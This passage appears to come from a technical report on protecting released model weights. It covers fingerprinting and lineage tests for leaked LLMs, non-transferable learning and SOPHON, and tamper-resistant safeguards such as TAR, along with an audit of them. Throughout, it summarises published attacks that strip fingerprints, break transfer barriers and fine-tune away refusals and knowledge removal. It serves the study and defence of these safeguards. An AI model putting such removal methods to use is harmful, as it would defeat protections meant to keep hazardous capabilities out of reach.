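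*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) piloted this method for large language models. The publisher chooses a confidential key and lightly fine-tunes the model to produce specific text whenever the key appears in a prompt. In tests on 11 popular models, the fine-tuning did not affect normal behaviour. The study describes the fingerprint as persistent even after extensive fine-tuning, though some later tests contradict this.

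Other designs replace the set answer with a statistical pattern, such as using certain words slightly more often, which becomes detectable over many answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) confines the pattern to one subject, which was mathematics in its test on a model with 3 billion weights. A thousand maths questions revealed the pattern, but a thousand questions on each of three other topics (code, medicine and general matters) did not. A thief would therefore have to know the subject before they could find the pattern.

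### Likeness between related models

Related models also resemble each other without any planted mark. A layer in a language model contains thousands of neurons, and their order is arbitrary. It comes from the random numbers with which training began, and ordinary fine-tuning does not rearrange them. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test whether two models share an ancestor:

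1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each neuron in one is to each neuron in the other.
2. Pair the neurons off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check how closely the pairing follows the original order, with neuron 1 paired with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on.

If two models are unrelated, their neurons pair up in random order. With only four neurons, the original order would come up by chance one time in 24, and with thousands it would almost never come up. The test converts each layer's result into a p-value, the probability that independently trained models would match at least this well, and combines the p-values from all layers.

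Zhu and colleagues tried this method on all 210 pairs among 21 public models of the same design, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after splitting off from Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself.

They also compared Miqu with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The p-value was about 2 × 10^−308, the smallest their software could report, whereas Llama 3.1 70B, an unrelated model of the same design, gave 0.57. This confirms Mensch's statement that the model came from Llama 2, but it does not show that Mistral did the retraining, because anyone could have retrained Llama 2. Showing that would require comparing Miqu with Mistral's original model.

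A holder can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that pairs the two models' neurons twice, using two parts of the same layer that a holder has to shuffle in the same way. If the models are related, the two pairings agree whatever the order. The test gave values close to zero for every related pair, even after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. But its error rate was only measured on 141 unrelated pairs, whereas the first test's is proven. *SELF* (2025) uses different features of the weights and found that a Llama 2 model still resembled the original after fine-tuning had badly damaged its performance.

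Similarity between outputs is weaker evidence. When Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to the next word, CodeLlama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models did. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests on outputs with exact error rates, but they require the developer's training data and either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

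None of these lineage tests is meant to catch a distilled model, which Zhu and colleagues count as independent of the original.

### Whose model it is, and whose copy

A lineage test could show whose model Miqu was, but if Mistral sent every customer the same weights, the test would match every customer's copy equally well and could not identify which one leaked.

Proof of origin alone can be enough to get a copied model withdrawn. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama3-V, which was released in 2024 without credit to the model it derived from, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Llama3-V's makers eventually withdrew it after members of the public compared the two models' behaviour.

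Contested cases need a more formal procedure, such as the one proposed in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The owner first compares the two models' answers. If these look suspicious, the owner asks a court for access to the other model's weights, and a trusted authority compares the two sets of weights. The authority also has to reject false claims, because someone could present a close relative of a successful model as its parent and demand credit. To guard against this, the procedure relies on the platforms that distribute models to keep the original records, so that a claimant cannot alter them.

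An accused customer could object that the developer knows every customer's mark and could have written one into a copy after the leak. The developer can answer that objection by depositing a hash of all the codes with a third party before it delivers the model. The deposit would not disprove a claim that the developer leaked the marked copy itself.

Even a correct match identifies only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. If an intruder steals the weights from a drug company's server, the stolen file carries the company's mark.

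### How often a match is a coincidence

Suppose a developer plants 10 secret prompts in each customer's copy, and a copy without a given prompt produces the expected answer by chance 1 time in 100. The developer accuses a customer if at least 4 of that customer's 10 prompts work on the leaked model. If the matches are independent, the probability of a false match for one innocent customer is

P(4 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k), for k = 4 to 10

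Nearly all of it comes from the term for exactly four matches, 210 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁶, and the total is about 2 in a million. The developer will compare the leaked model with every customer's prompts, though, so the chance of at least one false match among 1,000 customers is

1 − (1 − 0.000002)^1000 ≈ 0.2%

Lowering the threshold would let the developer catch more leakers whose copies have lost some of their marks, but it would also produce more false accusations. The last column below assumes that each of the real leaker's prompts has a 60% chance of still working.

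| Matches required | False match, one customer | False match, any of 1,000 customers | Real leaker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.011% | 10.8% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 0.000002% | 0.002% | 83.4% |

Making more comparisons raises the risk of a false match again. If the developer checks 1,000 suspicious models against 1,000 customers with a threshold of four, it makes a million comparisons and should expect about two false matches.

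These figures assume that chance matches on different prompts are independent. If the developer gave one customer ten similar prompts with similar answers, a model that produced one answer by chance might well produce the others. If one match guaranteed all ten, the false-match rate for each customer would be 1%, and at least one false match among 1,000 customers would be almost certain. The developer can measure the real rate by trying each customer's prompts on the other customers' copies. Unrelated models are a poor substitute because copies of the same model are much more likely to share odd answers.

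Making a fingerprint more durable can also make it less distinctive. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for classifiers, using inputs altered to change the model's answer. An input altered just enough to do so is distinctive, because independently trained models rarely change their answer at the same point, but a little fine-tuning can move that point past the input. An input altered well beyond that point survives fine-tuning, but other models begin to give the same answer. Yang and colleagues calculate the minimum distance past the point needed for durability and the maximum that preserves distinctiveness, and discard any input for which no distance satisfies both.

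### Survival under fine-tuning, merging and compression

Leaked models rarely stay unchanged. Within days of the Miqu leak, someone had converted the model from its quantised form to a more precise number format. Researchers therefore test whether fingerprints survive ordinary changes. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging (combining the weights of two models of the same design). The tests in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) include merges in which the fingerprinted model's share ranges from 10% to 90%.

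Compression seems to do the least harm. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) reports that one statistical watermark on a small Llama model had a detection score of 64.9 before quantisation to 4 bits and 66.4 after. A weaker version of the watermark scored 19.9 before and 21.4 after. *FPEdit* (2025), which plants set answers by editing a small part of the weights, found that nearly all of these answers survived quantisation. On average, more than 90% survived pruning of 5% to 20% of the model.

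Results conflict on whether marks survive fine-tuning. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several schemes by fine-tuning marked models for two passes through datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. This completely erased one scheme, Chain&Hash, and left Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable. *DNF* (2026) used 5,000 examples from each of two datasets. The success rate of a scheme it calls HashChain fell to 0%, but Instructional Fingerprinting still worked 100% of the time. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their marks after fine-tuning on either general instructions or medical conversations.

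The two January papers also disagree about merging. *KinGuard* merged a marked Llama 2 model with a model specialised in mathematics, which quickly erased both Chain&Hash and Instructional Fingerprinting. In *DNF*'s tests, HashChain had largely vanished when the models were merged in roughly equal shares, while Instructional Fingerprinting survived much better. Differences in the models and the amount of training may explain this. Each paper also introduces its own scheme and reports that it does well, so a developer should hesitate to rely on any of these numbers without testing its own model.

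Ordinary changes are also an easy test, because the people making them aren't trying to remove the mark. Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes against a hostile host who has the weights, knows how the scheme works but not the secret prompts, and offers the model to the public through an API. The host evaded 100% of the checks on eight schemes, 94% on EditMF and 65% on DSWatermark, while keeping the model useful.

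These losses would make the ten-prompt test in the example almost useless. If each prompt has only a 6% chance of working, as the EditMF figure implies, the developer would see four or more matches about 0.2% of the time. Lowering the threshold to two matches would raise this to about 12%, but almost every test would then falsely match at least one of 1,000 customers.

Nasery and colleagues tested only marks that a developer checks by sending prompts. A host that hides such a mark behind an API may still have weights that closely resemble the original's. If a court ordered the host to hand over the weights, a lineage test could show the resemblance. That would prove the model's origin, but it would identify the customer only if a mark in the weights had also survived.

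### Customers who pool their copies

Marking each customer's copy differently creates a weakness, because two customers can compare their files and find the marks wherever the weights differ.

Suppose that two customers have received these 8-bit codes and average their weights:

```
Customer A     1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0
Customer B     1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1
Average        1 ? ? 1 0 ? 0 ?
```

Averaging the two copies cancels the marks wherever their codes differ, because one copy's marks have moved the sum S up by 200 and the other's have moved it down by 200. The marks remain at full strength where the codes agree, and the customers cannot find them by comparing their files. In this example four bits survive, and one innocent customer in 16 would match them by chance.

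Longer codes help because two random 64-bit codes agree on about 32 bits, and the chance that any of 1,000 innocent customers matches all 32 is about 1 in 4 million. Larger groups do more damage because five customers agree on only about 4 of the 64 bits. If they manage to destroy the other 60, about 62 of the 1,000 innocent customers will match the remaining 4. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) applies Tardos codes, which are designed for this problem. They make 1s very common at some positions and very rare at others, so even a large group agrees on more of its bits.

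Secret prompts can be more fragile. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) studied a small image classifier that several data owners train together, each with a marked copy. Ordinary marks worked perfectly on the separate copies but did not survive when two copies were merged, because each mark depended on internal features of its own copy that the merge disrupted. *BlackCATT* (2026) also found ordinary marking insufficient, and it simulates merges during training to help the marks withstand them.

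Customers can also leave the copies separate and run them side by side. *OML* (2024) considers a group that sends each prompt to all its copies and either returns the most common answer or refuses to reply unless all the answers agree. A set answer planted in only one copy is then never returned. As a defence, the paper proposes planting many prompts in overlapping sets of copies, and it proves that with enough prompts, the developer can identify members of a group up to a chosen size. It also suggests using incentives and licence terms to keep groups small, perhaps to ten members.

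Pooling requires customers to find and trust each other, and to pay for several licences. *BlackCATT* points out that colluders cannot reliably estimate their chance of detection, so the threat of being caught can deter them even if the mark would have failed.

### What a developer can do with a match

A developer that knows which customer's copy leaked can stop sending that customer new models and claim damages if the contract allows it. It can also look for the cause, such as a shared password or an unprotected backup, and fix it before releasing the next version. If an intruder took the file, the claim for damages may depend on whether the contract required the customer to protect it.

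Marks would also be useful when the weights are encrypted to a protected processor. If an operator breaks the processor's protection and extracts the weights, the mark could show whose machine they came from. To mark each customer's copy, the developer would have to prepare a separate encrypted file for each customer and, if it used the Weight Custody Manifest, a separate manifest.

A match does not help the developer get the model back, and Mistral apparently did not try. VentureBeat noted that Mensch, instead of demanding Miqu's removal, suggested in a comment that the poster "might consider attribution". When a user asked for the model's removal in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one person promised to upload it again if it disappeared, and another said they were already sharing it by torrent, which spreads a file across many people's computers. Someone later built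 a larger model, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, by stacking three overlapping 40-layer blocks of the leaked weights. Its page credits Mistral with the original and recommends the company's newer official models.

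## Models trained not to transfer to other tasks: non-transferable learning and SOPHON

A developer cannot lock readable weights after publishing them, but it can choose which weights to publish. Suppose a company wants to release a model that recognises everyday objects in photographs, but does not want anyone to adapt it to guess people's sexual orientation. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives that as an example of misuse. The company could try to train a model that does the approved task well but is hard to adapt to the other. Every copy of the weights would then carry the restriction.

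### A loss that rewards failure on blocked data

A model usually works, to some extent, on data it was not trained on. For example, a network that has learned to read handwritten digits can also read some house numbers in street photographs. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method, NTL, meant to remove that ability. The developer chooses approved and blocked datasets, then trains the model to perform well on the approved data and fail on the blocked data.

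An image classifier has two parts. A feature extractor turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a small classifier at the end chooses a label from them. NTL trains both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis)

L_dis = min(β′, α′ · MMD)

L_S is the model's error on approved data, and L_A is its error on blocked data. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between the features of the two sets. Because of the minus sign, training lowers L_S and raises the product of L_A and L_dis.

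The caps β and β′, both set to 1, limit how much the blocked data can lower L. A classifier's loss has no upper limit, so without a cap the model could keep reducing L by getting worse on blocked pictures while neglecting the approved ones. With α at 0.1, as in the experiments, and L_dis at its cap, raising L_A from 4 to 10 lowers L by 0.6, and raising it further doesn't change L.

The training objective includes the feature distance because the classifier at the end is easy to replace. If only the classifier had learned to give wrong answers, the features would still contain the information needed for right ones, and someone could train a new classifier on a few labelled examples. Because the two terms are multiplied, wrong answers on blocked data improve the objective only slightly unless the features also move apart.

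A developer often does not know what data people will use. For that case, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained an image generator to produce variations on the approved pictures, at several distances from the originals, and used these as the blocked set. They also tried adding a faint pattern to every approved picture and blocking everything without it. Unlike a key stored in a chip, the pattern restricts which data the model works on rather than who can run it.

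### Results on digits and photographs

Non-transferable learning (NTL) worked well on simple images. Across five digit datasets, it reduced accuracy on the blocked datasets by about 80% relative to an ordinary model, and on the approved dataset by 1% to 2.3%. A model trained on digits with varied backgrounds correctly classified 97.0% of plain handwritten digits before NTL and 11.7% after, which is close to chance.

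Results varied more when the blocked data was unknown. The average drop in accuracy ranged from 61% to 83%, and a model trained on synthetic digits still correctly identified 39.2% of handwritten ones. With the faint pattern, a handwriting model scored 98.5% on approved pictures and averaged 13.0% on everything else.

The original NTL method worked poorly on harder tasks. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, compared five methods on nine groups of datasets. On DomainNet, one of the most complex, an ordinary model scored 45.6% on the approved images, while the NTL model scored only 7.6%, too low for a developer to have any reason to release it. On Office-Home, NTL kept nearly all its accuracy on the approved images but offered little protection, since accuracy on the blocked images fell only from 36.9% to 32.4%.

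### Attacks that restored the blocked accuracy

In its original tests, NTL withstood fine-tuning on up to 30% of the approved data. *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) then introduced TransNTL, an attack that broke NTL by changing the weights, using 10% of the approved data and no blocked data. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced JailNTL, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters blocked pictures so that the model treats them as approved. It used 1% of the approved data and some unlabelled blocked pictures.

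The table gives accuracy on the blocked pictures for NTL and a later variant, CUTI. CIFAR10 and STL10 are collections of small photographs, and VisDA has two sets of pictures of the same 12 kinds of object.

| Approved → blocked | Method | Ordinary model | Protected model | After TransNTL | After JailNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | NTL | 68.5% | 10.1% | 49.7% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | CUTI | 68.5% | 9.9% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
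| STL10 → CIFAR10 | NTL | 62.4% | 11.1% | 60.3% | 39.8% |
| STL10 → CIFAR10 | CUTI | 62.4% | 10.2% | 65.2% | 43.5% |
| VisDA | NTL | 34.0% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| VisDA | CUTI | 34.0% | 10.3% | 31.2% | 25.4% |

(The JailNTL tests used separately trained models, whose accuracy before the attack was within about a point of the figures shown.)

JailNTL needs only the model's numerical scores for each label, so keeping the weights private behind an API does not protect non-transferable learning against it.

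A developer can also use NTL to fingerprint a model, by training it to fail on pictures with a secret pattern and later checking a suspect model for that failure. Six removal methods had failed against this fingerprint, but TransNTL raised one model's accuracy on the marked pictures from 17.6% to 89.3%, which removed almost all evidence of ownership.

Hong, Shen and Liu also proposed a defence that trains the model in advance against their own attack. On CIFAR10 and STL10, the attack then no longer raised accuracy on the blocked data. On VisDA, it still raised that accuracy from 7.0% to 23.6%, compared with 31.2% without the defence.

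All these attackers lacked labelled data for the blocked task. Someone who wants to misuse a model will often have some and can fine-tune on it. Deng and colleagues did this to an NTL model and raised its accuracy on the blocked task from 10.3% to as much as 86.7%. The same fine-tuning brought an unprotected model to 85.1%, so NTL had given no protection. This is not surprising, because the NTL loss measures failure only at the published weights, not after someone changes them.

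### SOPHON: rehearsing the attack during training

SOPHON simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training. Its threat model assumes a strong attacker who has the model's weights and data for the blocked task, may know that the developer used SOPHON, and can fine-tune in any way. It also assumes that the developer knows which task to block and has examples of it.

If θ stands for the published weights and φ(θ) for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

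−L_blocked(φ(θ)) + μ · L_approved(θ)

averaged over many possible ways of fine-tuning. The number μ sets how much the approved task counts. NTL roughly corresponds to the special case in which the attacker does nothing and φ(θ) = θ.

No formula gives φ(θ), so SOPHON simulates it:

1. Copy the current weights and pick settings for an imaginary attacker at random, such as the size of each training step and whether to reset the model's last layer.
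2. Fine-tune the copy on the blocked task for 50 steps. After each step, measure how it does on other examples of that task.
3. Combine the 50 measurements, and adjust the original weights so that an attacker starting from them would do worse.
4. Train the original weights on the approved task, to repair any damage.
5. Repeat the whole cycle 800 times.

Doing the third step exactly would require tracing how each of the 50 fine-tuning steps depends on the starting weights, which takes a lot of computation. Deng and colleagues reduced the computation by using an approximation that leaves out part of this dependence.

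SOPHON also replaces the usual loss function, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's score for that answer has size 1 − p, so in normal training it shrinks as the model improves. When the aim is to make the model worse, the gradient grows as p falls, and training runs broke down. SOPHON instead minimises −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p. At p = 0.01, that size is 0.01 instead of 0.99, so training settles.

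That loss blocks one particular task, so it could stop a model from learning to classify faces by race while still allowing other uses of face pictures. An alternative loss trains the model to give every label the same probability. This loss needs no labelled examples and blocks every way of classifying the pictures in question.

### How well SOPHON resisted fine-tuning

The main experiment used CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million weights. The approved task was ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished classes of photograph, and the blocked task was CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The attacker fine-tuned the model in three ways, for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 5,000 steps. The last column gives the attacker's best result of the three.

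| Starting point | Accuracy on the approved task | Best accuracy on the blocked task after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (training from scratch) | – | 62.7% |
| Unprotected model | 99.6% | 85.1% |
| NTL model | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| SOPHON model | 96.2% | 15.2% |

With four other blocked datasets, accuracy after fine-tuning stayed between 8.8% and 19.6%. Across five classifier designs, the highest accuracy was 18.0%. Deng and colleagues also protected a small image generator against fine-tuning to produce faces. After 20 epochs, its error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch, and the protected generator could hardly remove the noise from a picture of a face.

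These results used Momentum as the optimiser, the rule that decides how far each weight moves at each step. Three other optimisers, which adapt the step size, made more progress, so the team ran them for another 30 epochs. Adadelta reached 78.8% and Adam 75.6%, both better than training from scratch. Adagrad averaged 49.8%, but its results varied so widely between runs that some attacks must have largely succeeded. SOPHON's training had simulated attacks that used Adam, so unfamiliar optimisers don't fully explain these results. The length of the attack also mattered, since the simulated attacks stopped after 50 steps and the real ones took thousands.

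Deng and colleagues point out that these attacks took 40 to 50 epochs, about ten times as long as training from scratch took to level off. But by their definition, an attack partly succeeds if it leaves the attacker better off than training from scratch would.

SOPHON did worse in an outside test. Hong, Xiang and Liu used it to protect an older type of classifier, VGG-13, then fine-tuned the model on blocked data equal to 10% of the training set. Accuracy on the blocked pictures rose from 24.8% to 72.9%, the highest figure among the five methods tested, although SOPHON was the only one designed to resist this attack. SOPHON had also cut accuracy on the approved task to 69.5%, from 88.2% for an ordinary model. The comparison may be unfair to SOPHON, since the benchmark limited training to 50 epochs and the SOPHON paper says the method needs an extremely large number. But the result shows how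 much the protection depends on the model and on how long the developer is willing to train it.

A group that includes several of SOPHON's designers has since applied the idea to text-to-image models. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) moves the image generator's safety filter into the weights, since a downloader could delete it from the code. The method trains the decoder, the part that produces the final picture, to turn unsafe content into a blank, then uses simulated fine-tuning to make this hard to undo. Unsafe prompts still produced no recognisable content after 500 steps of malicious fine-tuning, whereas two earlier safeguards failed after about two and ten steps. The claim covers only an attacker with a given budget, and 500 steps is a tenth of what the SOPHON team allowed in its main experiment.

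### When training from scratch is a weak yardstick

SOPHON's stated goal is to make fine-tuning the protected model require at least as many resources as training a new one. This is a reasonable target because an attacker can always ignore the published model and start from random weights, so no protection can make misuse harder than that. A scheme that reaches this level removes any advantage the attacker would have gained from the release.

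The attacker has a further option, which is to fine-tune some other model. The cost of the misuse is therefore

C = min(C_protected, C_scratch, C_other)

and a developer who publishes a protected model controls only the first of the three.

Even perfect protection against fine-tuning achieves little if an attacker can easily train a model from scratch. Reading digits was one of SOPHON's blocked tasks, and the protected model stayed near chance, but a network trained from scratch learned the task well. On CIFAR-10, SOPHON lowers the attacker's accuracy by about 22 percentage points, from 85.1% to 62.7%, if the attacker notices that fine-tuning is failing and trains from scratch instead. The loss is 70 points, down to 15.2%, only if the attacker keeps the protected model.

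An attacker could avoid even that loss by starting from another open model. Wang, Xu and colleagues began all their experiments with public networks trained on ImageNet, the much larger collection from which ImageNette comes. An attacker who downloaded one of these unprotected networks would probably do about as well as with the unprotected CAFormer. The attacker could also use any models the developer released before adopting the scheme.

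The yardstick matters most for a model that is very expensive to train and clearly better at the blocked task than any other downloadable model. Results from a classifier with 54 million weights don't show that SOPHON would protect such a model. Deng and colleagues did not test it on language models, and simulating attacks on a large one would take a lot of computation. Their standard set-up simulated one attacker on each of three GPUs in every cycle, for a total of 3 × 50 × 800 = 120,000 fine-tuning steps, 24 times as many as the attacker took in the main test.

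SOPHON also requires the developer to specify the blocked task in advance. This is feasible for a narrow classifier with a few foreseeable abuses, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and many of the harmful ones require the same knowledge as harmless ones. Hong, Xiang and Liu classify methods for preserving a language model's refusals as variants of the same approach.

### A secret subset of the weights

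Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, try to do without a list of blocked tasks. Their February proposal, Private Mask Pre-Training, is meant to make a language model hard to fine-tune for anything, except by people to whom the developer has given a secret. It applies from the beginning of training:

1. Train the model briefly and note which weights have the largest gradients, meaning that small changes to them affect the loss most.
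2. When the top 70% have become a stable group, record them in a list called the mask.
3. Carry out the rest of the training on those weights only. The other 30% take part in every calculation but never change.
4. Publish all the weights and keep the mask secret.

Someone with the mask fine-tunes only the trained weights. Fine-tuning without it also changes the weights that training left fixed, which is supposed to disrupt the model.

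The argument for why it should do so looks at a single fine-tuning step. If the step moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the step size, the loss on the original training text becomes roughly

L(θ) − η ∇L·g + ½η² gᵀHg

H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. The paper assumes that the loss curves upward in the directions of the untouched weights, so the last term makes the model worse. But for a small step the middle term matters more, because it shrinks in proportion to η, while the last term shrinks in proportion to η². The paper acknowledges that the middle term can have either sign, so its conclusion that the model gets worse does not follow. The calculation also concerns loss on the original text, while a fine-tuner cares about the new task.

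The experiments are more informative. The team trained GPT-2 and a 1.1-billion-weight model of the TinyLlama design, each with and without the method, and fine-tuned them on GLUE, a set of language tests. These are some of the results for TinyLlama when someone without the mask fine-tuned all its weights:

| Test | Protected model before fine-tuning | Protected model after | Ordinary model after |
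|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 50.8% | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 38.7% | 78.2% | 86.5% |
| Does a text answer the question? (QNLI) | 50.7% | 63.8% | 79.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 32.8% | 59.5% | 71.2% |

The method made fine-tuning less effective on every test, and changing the step size or training for longer did not remove the effect. But fine-tuning still improved the protected model by 17 percentage points, averaged over the nine columns of results, compared with 30 for the ordinary model. The smaller gain may be enough for an attacker who wants a harmful ability.

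Little evidence supports the claim that the method leaves the original model intact. Training lasted 20,000 steps on one GPU, with 32 passages of 256 tokens per step, or about 164 million tokens in total. That is one token for every seven weights in the larger model, far too few to produce a capable model. Before fine-tuning, the protected and ordinary models both scored close to guessing on several tests, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a loss of ability. It is not known whether a fully trained model could perform well with 30% of its weights left untrained, or whether the effect on fine-tuning would last.

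Wang, Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees only a few gradients and does not know the mask, the share of weights in it, or the typical gradients of trained and untouched weights. They argue that such an attacker could not tell trained weights from untouched ones, because their gradients overlap. Their chart of this overlap leaves out gradients close to zero, which they say belong mostly to untouched weights and which would be the most informative to an attacker. Anyone who has read the paper knows the default share of 70% and roughly what the gradients look like.

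Permitted users are a further risk because they all need the same mask, so a single leak is as damaging as the leak of a shared decryption key. At one bit per weight, the mask takes up about 138 megabytes for a model of this size. The developer can't issue a new one without training the model again. Permitted users with the mask did as well as or better than people without it, but according to the paper, the mask only partly makes up for the method's harm to fine-tuning.

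## Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning: TAR and the tests that followed

The SOPHON team worked with small image models. The most common safeguard for language models is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can undo it by fine-tuning. In a talk on *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mazeika (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 as an example. Its safeguards resisted hostile prompts well, but a couple of steps of fine-tuning removed them, and Mazeika thought someone had done this within a week of the model's release.

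Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the model's knowledge in place. The model learned chemistry and programming in pretraining, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Refusal training changes only whether the model uses that knowledge in an answer, so an attacker can reverse it without teaching the model the subject. A developer can try to make refusals harder to reverse or try to remove the knowledge.

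### TAR: an inner loop and an outer loop

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, August 2024) proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Like SOPHON, it simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The attacker in its threat model has the weights and can fine-tune them with any data and settings, but will not spend a significant fraction of the original training cost. The threat model excludes jailbreak prompts.

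The main version of TAR is meant to prevent a model from having knowledge of subjects useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard. Here, training pushes the numbers inside the model towards random values whenever the input is about the restricted subject.
2. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure how well the safeguard has survived in the copy, and calculate how to change the original weights so that it would survive better.
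4. Measure how well the original model still handles harmless text, and calculate a correction for any damage.
5. Apply both changes to the original weights, then start again with another simulated attack. This outer loop runs 750 times.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over many such attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard has survived. L_retain is low when the model predicts harmless text well and its internal activations on that text stay close to what they were before step 2. The two λs set how much each loss counts, and in most of the experiments L_TR counted four times as much as L_retain.

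As in SOPHON, the calculation in step 3 is an approximation. TAR treats the attack as a fixed change, attack(θ) = θ + Δ. It computes which way the attacked weights should move and moves the original weights the same way.

The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. The obvious choice is to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it, training produced a model on which the attacker's loss exploded in the first few steps and then stayed low, so the attack succeeded a little later. They switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words:

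H = −Σ p log₂ p

If four possible words each have a 25% probability, the entropy H is 2 bits. If one word has 97% and the others 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits. TAR trains for high entropy on the restricted subject after the attack, so the attacked model should still spread its probability across many words. Training with this loss eventually made the simulated attacks fail from start to finish.

### What TAR achieved in its designers' tests

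The team applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, and tested it on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself. The table shows the results from the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025). RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

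| Subject | Ordinary model | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, ordinary model → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Fine-tuning almost completely undid RMU, but models trained with TAR still scored near chance on average. However, TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

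The averages cover 26 different attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other subjects. The attacks varied in their data, step size, optimiser, length and the share of the weights trained. In biosecurity, 18 of the 26 left the model at 30% or below. But four, any one of which would be enough for an attacker, brought it back to between 60% and 68%, close to the ordinary model's 70.5%.

TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

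### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the September 2024 version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The same sentence in the ICLR version has "hundreds" instead of "thousands".

The tests supporting the sentence also changed. The earlier version covered attackers who fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps and used 28 attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long. The later version gave 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit, used that number by default, and averaged each attack over several runs with different random seeds. In both versions, TAR's training used simulated attacks of 64 steps.

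The ICLR version does not explain the change, but it thanks five researchers for useful discussions, all of whom had by then co-written an audit of TAR that contradicted the original claim. The audit is therefore the most likely reason for the change. The abstract's conclusion also changed in tone, from calling tamper resistance "a tractable problem" to saying that progress on it is possible.

### The audit by Qi and colleagues

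In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published an audit, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, in which they attacked two teams' released models by fine-tuning them. Both teams had claimed their models' safeguards could withstand such attacks. One was TAR's biosecurity model. The other used Representation Noising (RepNoise), which trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful material are close to random noise.

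Most of the changes the auditors made were minor:

| Change | Result in the original paper | Result in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Running three of TAR's own attacks five times each, with different random numbers | Two failed completely and one reached about 45% | The best run of each exceeded 60% |
| Shuffling the attacker's data (RepNoise) | The model kept refusing | At two step sizes, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as an unprotected model |
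| Using a standard public training program instead of the teams' own | – | Attacks on both models succeeded more consistently |
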